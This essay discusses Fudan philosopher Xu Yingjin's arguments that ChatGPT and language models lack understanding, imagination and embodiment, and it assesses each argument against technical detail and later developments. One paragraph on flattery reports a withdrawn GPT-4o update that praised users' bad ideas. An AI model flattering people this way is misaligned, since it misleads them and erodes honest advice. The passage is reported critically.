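# Xu Yingjin on ChatGPT and large language models

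## Xu Yingjin and his critique of deep learning before ChatGPT

Xu Yingjin (born 1978) is a professor of philosophy at Fudan University in Shanghai who works on the philosophy of language, the philosophy of artificial intelligence (AI) and Japanese philosophy. Since early 2023 he has argued in a series of articles that ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, does not understand language, and that general AI will need a different design. His objections predate ChatGPT and grew out of his long-standing criticism of deep learning, the technique behind it, which trains many-layered artificial neural networks.

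Xu has spent most of his career at Fudan University. According to the university's page *Yingjin Xu*, he took his doctorate there in 2004 with a prize-winning dissertation on Wittgenstein, spent 2007–08 at the University of Notre Dame, and became a full professor at Fudan in 2013. His main book, *Mind, Language and Machines*, came out the same year and relates Wittgenstein's philosophy to AI. Xu dates his work on AI to 2006 in his profile at the Berggruen Institute, a think tank that gave him its essay prize in 2024.

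Xu is not sceptical about thinking machines in general. Many philosophers read Wittgenstein as an opponent of "strong AI", the thesis that a programmed machine could in principle achieve real intelligence, and Stuart Shanker developed that reading most systematically. In *Does Wittgenstein Actually Undermine the Foundation of Artificial Intelligence?*, Xu (2016) tried to refute Shanker and reconcile Wittgenstein with AI. His criticism of language models is therefore aimed at their design, and he has an alternative design in mind.

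Xu's alternative is "small data" AI, which would reason well from few examples, as people do. He calls himself the philosophical representative of a Mandarin-speaking "small-dataism" campaign. His Berggruen Institute prize essay, *How to Digitalize Confucianism on a Planetary Scale*, has his most concrete cases. A household robot must cope with its owner's rare dialect, oddly placed furniture and particular illnesses, which data about normal users will miss. A robot on a spaceship near an unexplored planet would have no training data about the place, little electricity for running a large model and no network access. Xu also has a political motive, since a machine that learns at home can keep a family's data there, out of the hands of large companies. As evidence that big data is not the only option, he points to expert systems, older programs that encoded specialists' knowledge. He admits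 that they were notoriously bad at acquiring new knowledge, which is a large concession because deep learning is good at learning.

### How a network learns, and how a language model does

A neural network is a large arithmetic formula arranged in layers. The first layer takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Each unit in the next layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes on a result. The last layer produces the output, such as a score for "cat" and a score for "dog". The weights start out random, so the output is useless at first. Training repeatedly computes the output, compares it with a target and adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

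To illustrate the adjustment, suppose a network has only one weight, 0.5, which multiplies the input. The input is 2, so the output is 1, and the target is 3. The squared error is (1 − 3)² = 4. The rate at which the error changes as the weight changes is given by calculus as 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8. The minus sign means that a larger weight would lower the error, so the training program raises the weight by a small fraction of 8, here 0.05 × 8 = 0.4. The weight is now 0.9, the output 1.8, and the error 1.44. Backpropagation calculates this rate for every weight in a many-layered network, and a large network has billions of weights.

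A large language model is a network of this kind that works on text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are often only parts of words. In pre-training, the model receives a stretch of text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The target is the token that comes next in the document. Suppose the text is "the monk bowed to the", the next token is "master", and the model gave "master" a probability of 0.1. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of that probability, about 2.3. If training raises the probability to 0.4, the error falls to about 0.9. Developers train the model this way on enormous quantities of text.

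The resulting model can continue a document but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore add a stage of human feedback, in which people write sample answers and rank the model's attempts. Further training then makes the kind of answer they prefer more likely.

### The pupil at Shaolin

Xu explains neural networks with a kung fu lesson. The analogy appears in Xu (2023), *“常人”“自欺”与聊天软件* ("The They, Bad Faith and Chat Software"), an April article mostly about ChatGPT and conformity, but it is aimed at neural networks in general. A foreigner who knows no Chinese arrives at the Shaolin temple to study martial arts. If he and the master shared a language, the master could state the rules, which Xu loosely compares to older, symbolic AI. Since they don't, the pupil copies a movement and watches for a reaction. If the master smiles, the pupil remembers the movement and goes on. If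 the master rebukes him, he cannot ask what he did wrong, so he guesses, tries something else and waits again, until the master is satisfied. This is a terrible way to learn, and Xu thinks it works for computers only because they can make a vast number of guesses in a short time.

Much of the analogy is accurate. Nobody states the rules to a network, it learns only from correction, and it needs far more attempts than a person would. The analogy also captures Xu's main worry, that the pupil might end up performing the movement perfectly with no idea what it is for.

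"Guessing" is the wrong word, though. In the one-weight example, the training program calculated which way to move the weight and how far to move it relative to the size of the error. A master who taught by backpropagation would nudge every joint of the pupil's body towards the correct posture after each attempt, which is much more informative than a smile. Xu describes backpropagation correctly a page earlier but leaves it out of the story.

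The bigger omission concerns the master. Xu says that human labellers play this part for a neural network by attaching an accepted answer to every sample, and he concludes that mainstream AI depends on exploiting a great deal of human labour. That is a fair description of a program that learns to sort labelled photographs, and it fits the feedback stage of a chatbot. It does not fit pre-training, where a language model acquires most of its command of language, because the text supplies its own targets and no labeller is needed. A closer analogy would have no master, only a pupil locked in a room with an immense archive of films of monks at practice. He stops the film every second, predicts the next movement, and plays on to check. If anyone is exploited in pre-training, it is the people who wrote the text, who correspond to the monks in the films.

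### Four complaints from before ChatGPT

Xu had already made that version of the complaint before ChatGPT. *How to Make Artificial Intelligence Capable of Speaking Human Language?* (Xu and Chen 2022) criticized the whole field of natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. His co-author, Chen Meng, was a doctoral student at Fudan. The Chinese *Journal of Dialectics of Nature* published the article in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT came out, and had received the manuscript a year earlier.

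The article starts from the premise that the ability to speak some language is both necessary and sufficient for intelligence. Xu and Chen write that if aliens landed and held a fruitful two-hour conversation with us in fluent English, Chinese and Japanese, we would have no grounds for thinking them unintelligent. If the aliens hovered in silence instead, we should still credit them with language, because nobody could build a flying saucer without the division of labour that language makes possible. This premise has become awkward for Xu because current chatbots can keep up such a conversation in all three languages. He now needs to explain why fluent conversation is enough to show intelligence in aliens but not in chatbots.

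In 2022, Xu and Chen's first complaint was that language technology was fragmented. Google Translate translated, Amazon Comprehend extracted information from text, and other programs recognised speech or chatted, but no system combined these abilities as a human brain does. They argued that a translator who cannot explain the translated passage in his own mother tongue has not understood it, and that the same is true of software. They also thought integration unlikely in the foreseeable future, since the programs belonged to different companies and ran on incompatible principles. ChatGPT proved this forecast wrong before the end of the year. In April 2023, Xu himself listed text generation, question answering and summarising among its tasks. The obstacles did not matter, because a single network that predicts text can treat all of these as the same task.

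The second complaint was that language research had cut itself off from the rest of AI. People use language for practical purposes, such as making a decision or persuading someone, so speaking involves reasoning and a sense of other minds. Researchers nevertheless handled common-sense reasoning in separate projects and left out embodiment, the way that having a body gives words part of their meaning. Language models have since closed much of the gap between language and reasoning, and can now write programs and work through proofs. The point about embodiment holds up better, at least for models trained only on text.

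Xu and Chen's third point is that deep learning exploits human intelligence. Its language samples come from the internet and were written by people, so they compare the technology to the moon, which shines only by reflecting the sun. This is hard to dispute as a description of where the training text comes from. They also say that such systems can hardly produce suitable output without the support of the internet, whereas people converse well offline. This conflates training with use. A finished model keeps what it has learned in its weights, and a small one can run on a laptop without a network connection.

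Xu and Chen's last complaint is that big data handles puns, metaphors and irony badly, along with minority languages and dialects that have little presence online. The meaning of an ironic remark depends on the situation, so induction over past usage should not be able to settle it. Xu and Chen did not test this. They also underrate how much a language model takes in, since it computes each prediction from the whole preceding conversation, which contains some of the situation. Their point about dialects is stronger, because a person can eventually learn a dialect from a few teachers, while pre-training needs vastly more text than those teachers could supply.

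### The philosophy underneath

Xu and Chen trace these engineering troubles to four unsettled questions in philosophy. One is whether language represents the world outside the speaker or the speaker's own ideas. They match the first answer with SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's early system for conversing about a simulated world of toy blocks, because its programmer supplied the facts of that world as settled. They match the second with programs that contain only relations among their own symbols and leave open whether these match anything outside. Xu and Chen prefer this "mortal's view" to SHRDLU's "God's-eye view", because a system designed as if its knowledge were complete has no basis for revising it. Oddly, a language model is closer to the view they prefer, since it too starts from relations among symbols, with no list of settled facts.

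They next ask whether the rules of language are innate or learned. Noam Chomsky holds that all human languages share a deep universal grammar. Xu and Chen favor something more minimal, a basic set of ways to combine simple signs, like mortise and tenon joints, from which each language builds its own grammar. If the mind already held every grammatical switch, they argue, Chinese speakers would not find the more complicated grammar of Japanese an extra burden, but they plainly do. The argument is not decisive, because a Chomskyan can reply that a learner who already has a switch must still learn to set it.

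The third question is how language relates to the rest of the mind. John Searle grounds acts like promising or asserting in mental states such as intention and belief, and Jerry Fodor posits an inner language of thought beneath public speech. Xu and Chen conclude from both that studying speech alone is shallow. They argue that verbal behaviour varies endlessly, so anyone who maps inputs to outputs would never finish collecting data, while a model of the underlying mind would generate the variety by itself. They compare this approach to Newton's mechanics, which was not aimed at any particular application but turned out to have countless uses. This is the philosophical core of small data and also its biggest risk, because engineers would have to put off useful products until somebody has a theory of the mind.

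Finally, Xu and Chen consider how much of a body a language user needs, drawing on Kant by way of cognitive linguistics. They break the concept "enter" down into simple spatial patterns: an object, a path from a source to a goal, and a container. A bat that navigates by echo and a pigeon that navigates by magnetism could both have this concept. Xu and Chen therefore propose that engineers list such concepts, draw up their patterns and turn the patterns into algorithms. They admit that nobody has a mature method for the last step. They mention attempts with neural networks and say they doubt them but, for lack of space, don't explain why.

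### NARS and its measure of belief

Xu and Chen think the program that best fits their view of grammar is NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System of the computer scientist Pei Wang of Temple University in Philadelphia. Xu knows NARS through working with Wang, whose *Curriculum Vitae* lists two papers they wrote together, in 2012 and 2018. Wang defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources, so NARS treats every statement about the world as open to revision. It stores statements of the form "S is a kind of P", such as "ravens are black things", draws conclusions by chaining them, and records how well experience supports each statement.

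That record consists of two numbers, which Wang (2010) defines as follows in *Non-Axiomatic Logic (NAL) Specification*. Let w be the total amount of evidence about a statement, and let w+ be the amount that supports it.

- Frequency: f = w+/w
- Confidence: c = w/(w + k)

Frequency is the share of the evidence that is favourable. Confidence measures how much evidence there is relative to a fixed amount k of future evidence. Wang lets k be any positive constant, a kind of personality setting. An early version, in the 1993 conference paper *Belief Revision in Probability Theory*, used k = 2.

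Wang's notes *NARS as an AGI* use ravens as an example. If the system has met four ravens, three of them black, and k is 1, then f = 3/4 = 0.75 and c = 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. If it had met a hundred ravens, seventy-five of them black, f would still be 0.75 but c would be about 0.99. A single probability of 0.75 would not show that difference. Confidence indicates how far new evidence can still shift a belief. If the next raven is white, f drops from 0.75 to 0.6 in the small sample, but only to about 0.74 in the large one.

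NARS has a clear appeal for Xu, since it can draw a provisional conclusion from four birds and correct it with the fifth, without needing a million labelled photographs. But it can calculate only after somebody has decided what counts as a raven and what counts as black. NARS takes its input as sentences in a formal language called Narsese, and photographs and everyday speech do not come in that form. Work on the system continues, and *DriftScript* (2026) presents a new programming language for NARS agents. Xu and Chen argue that NARS is suited to handling human language, but they report no NARS program that translates a paragraph or recognises a pun.

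## April 2023: conformity, bad faith and the lack of imagination

In April 2023 Xu published two articles about ChatGPT in Chinese journals. In the *Social Science Front* article, Xu predicts that the chatbot's users will absorb conventional opinion and lose the habit of questioning it. In the *Study & Exploration* article, Xu asks whether AI can have imagination and concludes that it can never have the full human kind. Both articles use the same small experiment, in which Xu asked ChatGPT to write a scene between Brutus and Caesar.

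Xu begins the first article by denying that ChatGPT is a real scientific innovation. He sees it as an old technology, the chatbot, combined with deep learning and backed by a brutal amount of spending. Others in Shanghai shared this view. In *ChatGPT爆红，带来哪些启示？* ("ChatGPT Is a Hit: What Can We Learn?"), a newspaper column from February, Li (2023) reported experts' opinion that the technology was nothing special and that Chinese equivalents would soon appear. Xu's Fudan colleague Wang Xingfu (2023) disagreed. In *后人类纪文明的到来与 ChatGPT 的终极之问* ("The Arrival of Posthuman Civilisation and the Ultimate Question of ChatGPT"), he called GPT a great technical breakthrough because it had got AI working in natural language.

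Xu's other April article also undercuts the claim. In it he identifies pre-training as what is new about ChatGPT and describes it correctly, which he had not done in the Shaolin analogy. In his example, the model learns to expect the second half of a Chinese proverb (time reveals the heart) after the first (a long road tests the horse). Xu is criticizing the whole approach, which did contain a new idea, although he could still say that ChatGPT itself invented little, since pre-training was already some years old.

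### The They and bad faith

"The They" (*das Man*) is Martin Heidegger's name for the anonymous "everyone" whose opinions people repeat without making them their own. Jean-Paul Sartre's concept of "bad faith" builds on it. Xu distinguishes bad faith from ordinary self-deception. His example of the latter is Hitler in the Berlin bunker, who still believed that a relief army would come although he knew the Soviets had surrounded him. Sartre's concept concerns the particular false belief that a person can only ever play the role he already has. A café waiter in bad faith treats being a waiter as a fixed fact about himself, while dimly aware that he could do something else. Freedom in this sense is compatible with facing reality. Unlike a prisoner who dreams that aliens will rescue him, a captured resistance fighter who knows he can still choose whether to talk is not deceiving himself.

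Xu readily admits that ChatGPT has no self to deceive, and his claim is about tools. The family car gave people more freedom of movement, whereas hallucinogenic drugs trapped many of them in a false world. He groups ChatGPT with the drugs.

In February, Xu (2023) had raised a related worry in *ChatGPT 时代我们的“脸面”何在* ("Where Is Our 'Face' in the Age of ChatGPT?"). He argued that science depends on face, because researchers put their names to their work and lose face if it is wrong. In his view, search engines did not undermine this system, because they sent the reader to a page that somebody was responsible for. ChatGPT's answers had no author and no reliable sources, and they expressed what people in general think. Xu imagined a king who forced all his subjects to order takeaway, so that nobody had to cook and the country eventually had no great chefs.

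### Four ways to strengthen conventional opinion

The April article gives four mechanisms by which ChatGPT is supposed to do this. The first concerns the people who rate its answers in the human-feedback stage. Citing *Time* magazine, Xu writes that OpenAI subcontracted this rating, through the firm Sama, to workers in Kenya and other poor countries for less than two dollars an hour. He reasons that workers paid so little will rush and give conventional verdicts, because unconventional ones take more thought.

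The psychology is plausible, but he has the wrong workers. The headline he cites is about making ChatGPT "less toxic", which was the job of the workers in Kenya. They labelled descriptions of violence and abuse so that a filter could be trained to detect them. The work was grim, and it is fair to be angry about the pay, but we can't infer much from their work about the people who decided which answers were good, or how long those people thought about it.

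Xu also cites a 2023 study by Jochen Hartmann and colleagues that found a pro-environmental, left-libertarian leaning in ChatGPT's answers, and he blames the views of OpenAI's management. The leaning could just as well come from the training text or the raters. His better point is that political liberalism is different from freedom in Sartre's sense. An American who always votes for Democrats might have sincere reasons to back a Republican once, and Xu doubts that a chatbot running on fixed internal rules could follow such a switch.

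Xu also says that ChatGPT is stuck in the past. When he tried it, it could not deal with events after 2021, such as the war in Ukraine. This complaint soon became outdated. In *ChatGPT 等语言大模型到底做对了什么？* ("What Did ChatGPT and Other Large Language Models Actually Get Right?"), the linguist Yuan Yulin of the University of Macau (2025) describes a version that searches the web live, although it also got the dates of a music festival wrong. More fundamentally, Xu argues that the They belongs to the past and freedom to the future, so a system that learns from old text can only repeat. Wu (2025), who approaches ChatGPT through Edmund Husserl's phenomenology, agrees that ChatGPT has a problem with time but defends its reliance on big data. People also learn from old text, as Copernicus did when he read Ptolemy.

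The last mechanism is flattery. ChatGPT adapts to a user's habits of speech. This looks like respect for the individual, but Xu calls it unprincipled because real respect would include disagreement. This is the strongest of the four. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering, even about bad ideas. Xu goes too far when he adds that crowds of users could systematically change what ChatGPT tells everyone. The model responds to what a user types within a conversation, but its weights change only if the developer trains it again.

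Xu says that a statistical machine treats the most widely accepted opinion as the correct one, so the technology filters out eccentrics. He uses Copernicus as an example. If ChatGPT had existed in Ptolemy's time, it would probably have labelled the sun-centred theory wrong forever.

He is probably right about the default answer, though nearly every astronomer of the time would have given the same one. But "filters out" is wrong, because the most likely continuation of three pages by a heliocentrist is more heliocentrism. Developers can also train a model to give correct answers rather than typical ones where they can check the answers. Yuan reports that OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that learned to reason step by step through reinforcement learning, scored 83% on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 13% for GPT-4o.

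The four mechanisms also don't fit together well. The raters push ChatGPT towards the average opinion, the management towards its own, and flattery towards whatever the user already thinks. If the flattery charge is true, a sixteenth-century ChatGPT would have told Copernicus that his theory was brilliant. In the second article, Xu says that this flattery may drive people further apart, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that ChatGPT makes everyone think alike. He could answer that people may conform within their own camp while the camps drift apart, and that none of them is thinking for themselves. But that would be a claim about users, and Xu presents no evidence about them. He only predicts that they will assume an answer must be right because it came from ChatGPT.

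### Brutus and Caesar

Xu's evidence is a conversation he had with ChatGPT on 17 February 2023. He asked it in Chinese to write, in the style of Shakespeare, the last exchange between Brutus and Caesar in the Senate on 15 March 44 BC, and told it that the two had been friends.

ChatGPT produced a speech in which Brutus says that irresistible forces are driving him, that he feels endless remorse, and that he hopes Caesar's soul will find peace in heaven. Xu found it long-winded. He objected that heaven is out of place among pre-Christian Romans, and that Brutus had become a little man acting under pressure, when the point of the assassination is that he chose it. The second objection is good, but the first is a bit harsh, because Xu had told the program to imitate Shakespeare, whose own *Julius Caesar* includes an anachronistic striking clock.

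He then asked why the historical Brutus killed Caesar. ChatGPT gave the textbook answer about Caesar's concentration of power and the discontent of the nobles. The program therefore had this information but had not used it when writing the scene. Xu takes this to show that it cannot connect what it has stored with the task on its own.

Xu admits that the result was clearly better when he told it to work the history in. Brutus now accuses Caesar of overstepping the Senate and says that his own motive is loyalty, not a private grudge. Xu complains that this last claim is a Hollywood cliché, and that a nobleman wouldn't speak openly of the nobles' interests.

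Xu next asked for a hesitant Brutus and got one who calls Caesar a great leader, says the country is in chaos and doesn't know what to do. Xu asks how a great leader could cause chaos, but it seems one easily could. Shakespeare's Brutus loves Caesar and kills him for being a danger to Rome.

For the last attempt, Xu supplied the psychology himself. Brutus has a political reason and a personal one, that he and Caesar love the same woman, and the two are entangled and contradictory. In ChatGPT's version, Brutus starts with the good of Rome and then announces that he is in love and that Caesar is in the way. Caesar points out the contradiction, and Brutus replies that his love has gone beyond country and politics. Xu thinks this is dreadful, and it is. No politician would admit the private motive aloud. A man in bad faith would hide it behind the public one, and he would not need Caesar to point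 out the contradiction.

Xu then wrote a rival scene. In it, Caesar mentions a woman called Silvia. Brutus becomes furious and insists that this is about Cleopatra, whose son by Caesar must not inherit. Caesar asks why, then, the name Silvia upsets him so much. Brutus concedes that it is partly about her, recovers by invoking all the pure Romans Caesar has deceived, and stabs him in the name of the Senate and the people. The dying Caesar asks whether Brutus hasn't deceived himself today.

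This is a better scene. Swapping Silvia for Cleopatra, a woman with political significance, is a clever way to show a man hiding from his own motive. But the scene breaks Xu's own rules. He faulted ChatGPT for having Caesar expose the contradiction, but his own Caesar does so twice. He also says a self-deceiver cannot knowingly state the inconsistency in his beliefs, but his Brutus comes close to stating it.

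The comparison is very weak as a test. Xu set the task, wrote the competing scene and judged both, knowing which was which. He knew that the scene had to show self-deception, but the prompts, as he reports them, never asked for it. Adding a sentence saying that Brutus must hide the second motive even from himself would have helped to show whether ChatGPT couldn't do it or just hadn't been asked. Xu also prints only one output per prompt, although he says in the second article that ChatGPT often gave different answers to the same question at different times. He could easily have run each prompt several times and asked a few readers to judge the scenes without knowing who wrote them.

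Xu builds a "new Turing test" from this: a program has the intelligence of a human writer if and only if its dialogue can reveal its characters' inner struggle with bad faith. Many human writers never attempt this and would fail the "only if" condition. Xu doesn't really believe the "if" condition, because he grants that a clever programmer could train a system on his Silvia scene and get better dialogue, but dismisses this as copying.

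He expected later versions to fail as well. He argues that self-deception may follow patterns, but there is no fixed recipe for describing it, because the writer has to convey a motive that the character cannot speak. Writers do this by drawing on context from outside the conversation, such as Cleopatra's position in Roman politics. Because deep learning trains on short passages, he says, it could never work out how any two sentences in *War and Peace* are related, or read a new novel and list its characters.

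That part of the forecast has failed. The original ChatGPT could take in only roughly 3,000 English words at a time, so the limit Xu described was real, but it was a limit on length. In 2024 Google released Gemini 1.5, which could take in a million tokens, enough for all of *War and Peace*, and listing a novel's characters is now a routine request. Xu's experiment could not show whether a model can write self-deception as well as a good novelist, which is a separate question.

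### Miki's four criteria

In the second article, Xu takes a different approach to the same scene, relying on Miki Kiyoshi (1897–1945), a Marxist-influenced member of the Kyoto School of Japanese philosophy. Kant held that imagination prepares what the senses deliver so that the intellect can apply its concepts. Miki made imagination the common root of the senses and the intellect. His "constructive imagination" (*kōsōryoku*) forms images by joining *logos* (reason and language) with *pathos* (feeling), and these images can spread from one mind to a whole people, as myths do.

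Xu draws four criteria from this:

- Embodiment: the ability to perceive as a body does and to form inner images.
- Will: emotions, and the drive to commit oneself to something.
- Practice: contact with the material world, and correction by it.
- Social cohesion: sharing images in a way that binds people together.

Xu thinks ChatGPT fails all four. It has no body, so it has no images. Human will and emotion grew out of surviving and spreading genes, and ChatGPT does neither. It can process a recipe but cannot cook an edible sweet-and-sour carp. He also thinks it divides people more than it unites them.

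Xu's argument rests mostly on embodiment, which he now uses to explain what went wrong with Brutus. He argues that ChatGPT has never felt shame, so it could not know that a man who is ashamed of something avoids mentioning it. More training text would not help, he says, because people talk about something different instead every time, and a listener has to work out what they are avoiding from a few remarks by modelling the speaker's mind. This is his small-data argument again. It is a reasonable account of what people do, but it doesn't show that a system trained on millions of evasive conversations could not learn to do the same.

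Xu's other example is a novelist writing about life on Venus. Xu supposes that no such fiction exists to learn from. The novelist reads about the crushing pressure and the sulphuric acid clouds, paces the study, and imagines the gravity by mentally subtracting 16.3% from his own weight. (The correct figure is about 10%.) The novelist does draw on bodily experience here, but everything he knows about Venus came from reading, and a language model can be trained on the same books.

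### Mary and the traffic light

Xu borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Frank Jackson to show what is missing. Mary has lived her whole life in a room without colours, where she has learned everything about colour from books. She can say which visible light has the longest wavelength and whether orange lies between red and yellow. When she leaves the room and sees red, she is astonished. Jackson used this to argue that the physical facts leave something out. Xu compares ChatGPT to Mary, who knows that cars stop at a red light but couldn't obey the rule on her first day outside, because she wouldn't know which light was red. He adds that ChatGPT therefore cannot imagine what traffic would be like in a country where green means stop.

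Only the first half of this argument works. Mary could predict that foreign drivers would cause accidents in the country where green means stop, because the puzzle is about conventions and she knows them. Nor would anyone say that she doesn't understand English, so if ChatGPT is like her, it understands a great deal.

Yuan's work supports this reading, though he does not present it as a reply to Xu. He compares language models to people born blind, who learn from conversation that grass is green and the setting sun is red. He thinks text contains an approximate, sometimes distorted, model of the world. To show this, he took the first 500 sentences containing the word "table" from a Chinese corpus and picked out 33. Together, these show that tables have legs and flat tops, that people eat, write and play mahjong at them, that dogs wait underneath for crumbs, and that hitting your head on one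 leaves a bump. He did the same on a smaller scale with "hungry", though he accepts that a model never feels hunger.

The exercise proves that the text contains the information, but not that a model extracts it, since Yuan chose the sentences and already knew what a table was. He also mentions a less favourable result, in which GPT-4 was only about 60% accurate at predicting how common-sense actions, such as boiling water, change a simulated scene.

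Yuan's tests on difficult sentences are more useful evidence of what a model can get out of text. In *从三种复杂句看ChatGPT是不是随机鹦鹉?* ("Is ChatGPT a Stochastic Parrot? The Evidence of Three Kinds of Complex Sentence"), Yuan (2025) asked ChatGPT about an ambiguous Chinese sentence on Tolkien's opposition to biographies of himself. ChatGPT found two of the three possible readings. It could also say whether "they" were lying in a chain of the form "we know they know we know they are lying". It failed on a line by the writer Lin Jinlan, roughly "among the mouths that curse you is my mouth", and invented a hidden figure who orders the cursing. It also failed to translate an English sentence with nested clauses about a man, a woman, a child and a bird. That sentence, from a book by a professional linguist, lacked a verb. ChatGPT supplied the verb when listing who did what to whom, but said the grammar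 was fine.

Yuan also tested ChatGPT alone, and he sometimes gave it heavy hints. But readers can check the answers to most of his questions, so his tests are better evidence than the Brutus scene. He concludes that ChatGPT grasps the linguistic meaning of sentences but may miss the feelings and social intentions behind them, and that it lacks the bodily side of meaning altogether. Xu could accept those limits, but Yuan's claim that ChatGPT grasps linguistic meaning contradicts Xu's claim that it handles words without understanding them.

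### Sensors, robot chefs and legal persons

Xu thinks that giving ChatGPT a camera would not be enough to answer the Mary argument, because people don't work like a statistics engine with sensors plugged into it. He places the schemas of cognitive linguistics, such as the linguist Ronald Langacker's diagram for the verb "enter", between sensation and language. Image recognition by deep learning skips this layer and takes in raw pixels, so it makes mistakes that no person would, such as taking a turtle for a rifle. Xu prefers the psychologist Irving Biederman's theory that human vision builds every object out of at most 36 basic shapes, which can pair up in over 74,000 ways. That would explain how people can picture things they have never seen. He thinks engineers could build such a system, perhaps on NARS, but not with deep learning.

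Events have contradicted Xu's view about sight. OpenAI announced GPT-4, which accepts images as well as text, in March 2023, the month before the article appeared. Such models convert pieces of an image into the same sort of numbers as words and learn the links between them, without anyone listing shapes for them. They can identify a red light in a photograph of a junction. They may still lack Mary's astonishment, but Xu's example was about braking, which doesn't depend on it.

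Taste and pain are harder because they depend on the biology of a living body, so Xu claims that any future AI could meet the embodiment criterion only in part. It could build a small house and change the plan when the ground turned out to be wet, but it could not be a great chef, because it could never imagine the taste of a new dish and then check it with its own tongue. He says the same of wine tasters and tea roasters. He allows that an AI could have a kind of emotion, such as an alarm state that concentrates its resources when something threatens its survival. But it would not understand love, because it would have no need to reproduce, or the fear of death, because its memory could be copied forever. So it could not give people the shared myths that Miki had in mind.

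Xu bases all this on what he calls an undeniable conceptual fact, that AI is not alive. This makes his conclusion nearly true by definition. If full human imagination includes everything that comes from having a human body, nothing without a human body can have it. By the same standard, a person born without a sense of smell lacks full human imagination, but nobody would say that such a person has no imagination. The interesting question is how much a mind can imagine without a given sense, and Yuan's comparison with blind people suggests that it can imagine quite a lot.

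Xu also applies his argument about imagination to the law. He argues that legal personhood presupposes free will, and that free will presupposes the ability to imagine different futures, including the one after one's own death, which inheritance law deals with. He thinks an AI that may never die cannot properly imagine that future, so he sees no reason to treat even an advanced AI as more than a tool. But the law does not require imagination for personhood. A newborn baby is a legal person and can inherit a house before it can imagine anything about death. A company is also a legal person, and it can own property and go to court without any imagination. There may be good reasons to deny AI systems legal personhood, but the lack of a human imagination is not a sufficient one.

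## Late 2023 and 2024: hallucination, and what scientists can still do with ChatGPT

By autumn 2023 Xu had softened his tone. In *缺乏知识图谱构建能力的ChatGPT* ("ChatGPT Lacks the Ability to Build Knowledge Graphs"), in that year's fifth issue of *Jianghuai Tribune*, Xu (2023) grants that training on an enormous scale gave ChatGPT surprising "emergent" abilities, which a system gains by getting bigger. (He puts the training text at 570 terabytes. OpenAI's figure for the filtered web text behind GPT-3 was 570 gigabytes, a thousandth of that.) He also thinks scientists can do useful work with ChatGPT, and takes much of his evidence from Fudan colleagues who spoke at a Shanghai conference that July.

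He still denies that ChatGPT understands anything. On that basis, he predicts that models of this kind will not make real discoveries and that more data and computing power will not stop them from hallucinating (confidently stating things that are false or invented).

### The chief and the motorcycle

Xu starts by arguing that every human norm, whether of grammar, ethics or scientific method, clearly separates what conforms to it from what doesn't. He thinks statistics turns this difference in kind into a difference of degree. Human knowledge, in his view, also depends on sharp distinctions. He describes it as a knowledge graph, a map of discrete items and the relations between them. In an example he borrows from Robert Pirsig's *Zen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance*, the cylinder on a mechanic's map belongs to the engine's power train and definitely not to its lubrication system.

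According to Xu, pre-training destroys this map by breaking knowledge into tokens, much as a blender breaks open the cells of a fruit. ChatGPT's "attention" mechanism restores some of the structure by connecting words that are far apart, but only as a statistical imitation.

He imagines a tribal chief with a superb memory and no knowledge of modern technology, who watches a visitor assemble a motorcycle several thousand times. Eventually the chief can assemble one too, and his people think he understands motorcycles. But he has only memorised the order of the steps. He can't change the order, or apply what he learned on a Honda to a BMW, unless he has seen the visitor do it. A real mechanic who finds that a cylinder part hasn't arrived can leave that job half done and work on the lubrication system in the meantime.

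The chief illustrates rote learning well, but it isn't clear that ChatGPT learns by rote, since it constantly produces sentences that nobody wrote before. A system that works by degrees can also give a yes-or-no result, as a smoke detector does when it measures the amount of smoke and either goes off or doesn't.

The argument also counts against NARS, which grades every belief by the evidence. If degrees of belief blur the line between knowledge and ignorance, they should do so in NARS too. Xu could reply that NARS at least keeps its concepts as separate items, but that would be an objection to how language models store knowledge, not to statistics as such.

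### Fermat's Last Theorem

Xu says that researchers at the frontier have to redraw the map, citing Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. In his telling, mathematicians treated this as an algebra problem from 1637 until 1955, when Taniyama Yutaka connected it with elliptic curves, and Andrew Wiles followed that path to a proof in 1995. Xu thinks ChatGPT can at most imitate the existing map, and he compares expecting real innovation from it to climbing a tree to catch fish.

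Xu's history is wrong, but the error doesn't weaken his argument. Taniyama proposed a link between elliptic curves and modular forms, a family of highly symmetrical functions, but he wasn't working on Fermat's Last Theorem. Gerhard Frey made that connection in the 1980s, when he argued that a solution aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ would produce a very strange elliptic curve, y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ), which should have no matching modular form. Ken Ribet proved in 1986 that it could have none. Wiles then showed that every curve of the relevant type does have one, completing the proof with Richard Taylor's help. Frey is a better example of Xu's point than Taniyama, because he saw that a problem about whole numbers was really a problem about curves.

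### Two discoveries by AI

Xu's forecast faced a serious test in May 2026, when an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős. In 1946 Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. His best arrangement was a square grid, scaled so that points lie one unit apart in many directions. For instance, 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so a point well inside a grid with spacing 1 has sixteen others at distance √65, but only four at distance 1. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 puts those sixteen points one unit away.

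With larger numbers of this sort, Erdős made the count grow slightly faster than n. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, so the exponent on n would always approach 1 as n grows. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+ε) pairs, for some fixed ε > 0.

The proof used tools from algebraic number theory. According to The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*, the mathematicians involved had thought it far-fetched to apply them to such a basic problem in plane geometry. One can treat the points of a grid as numbers of the form a + bi. From there, the model kept the scale fixed and moved to richer and richer number systems. The more obvious approach, taking bigger and bigger pieces of one richer number system, only gives Erdős's old result.

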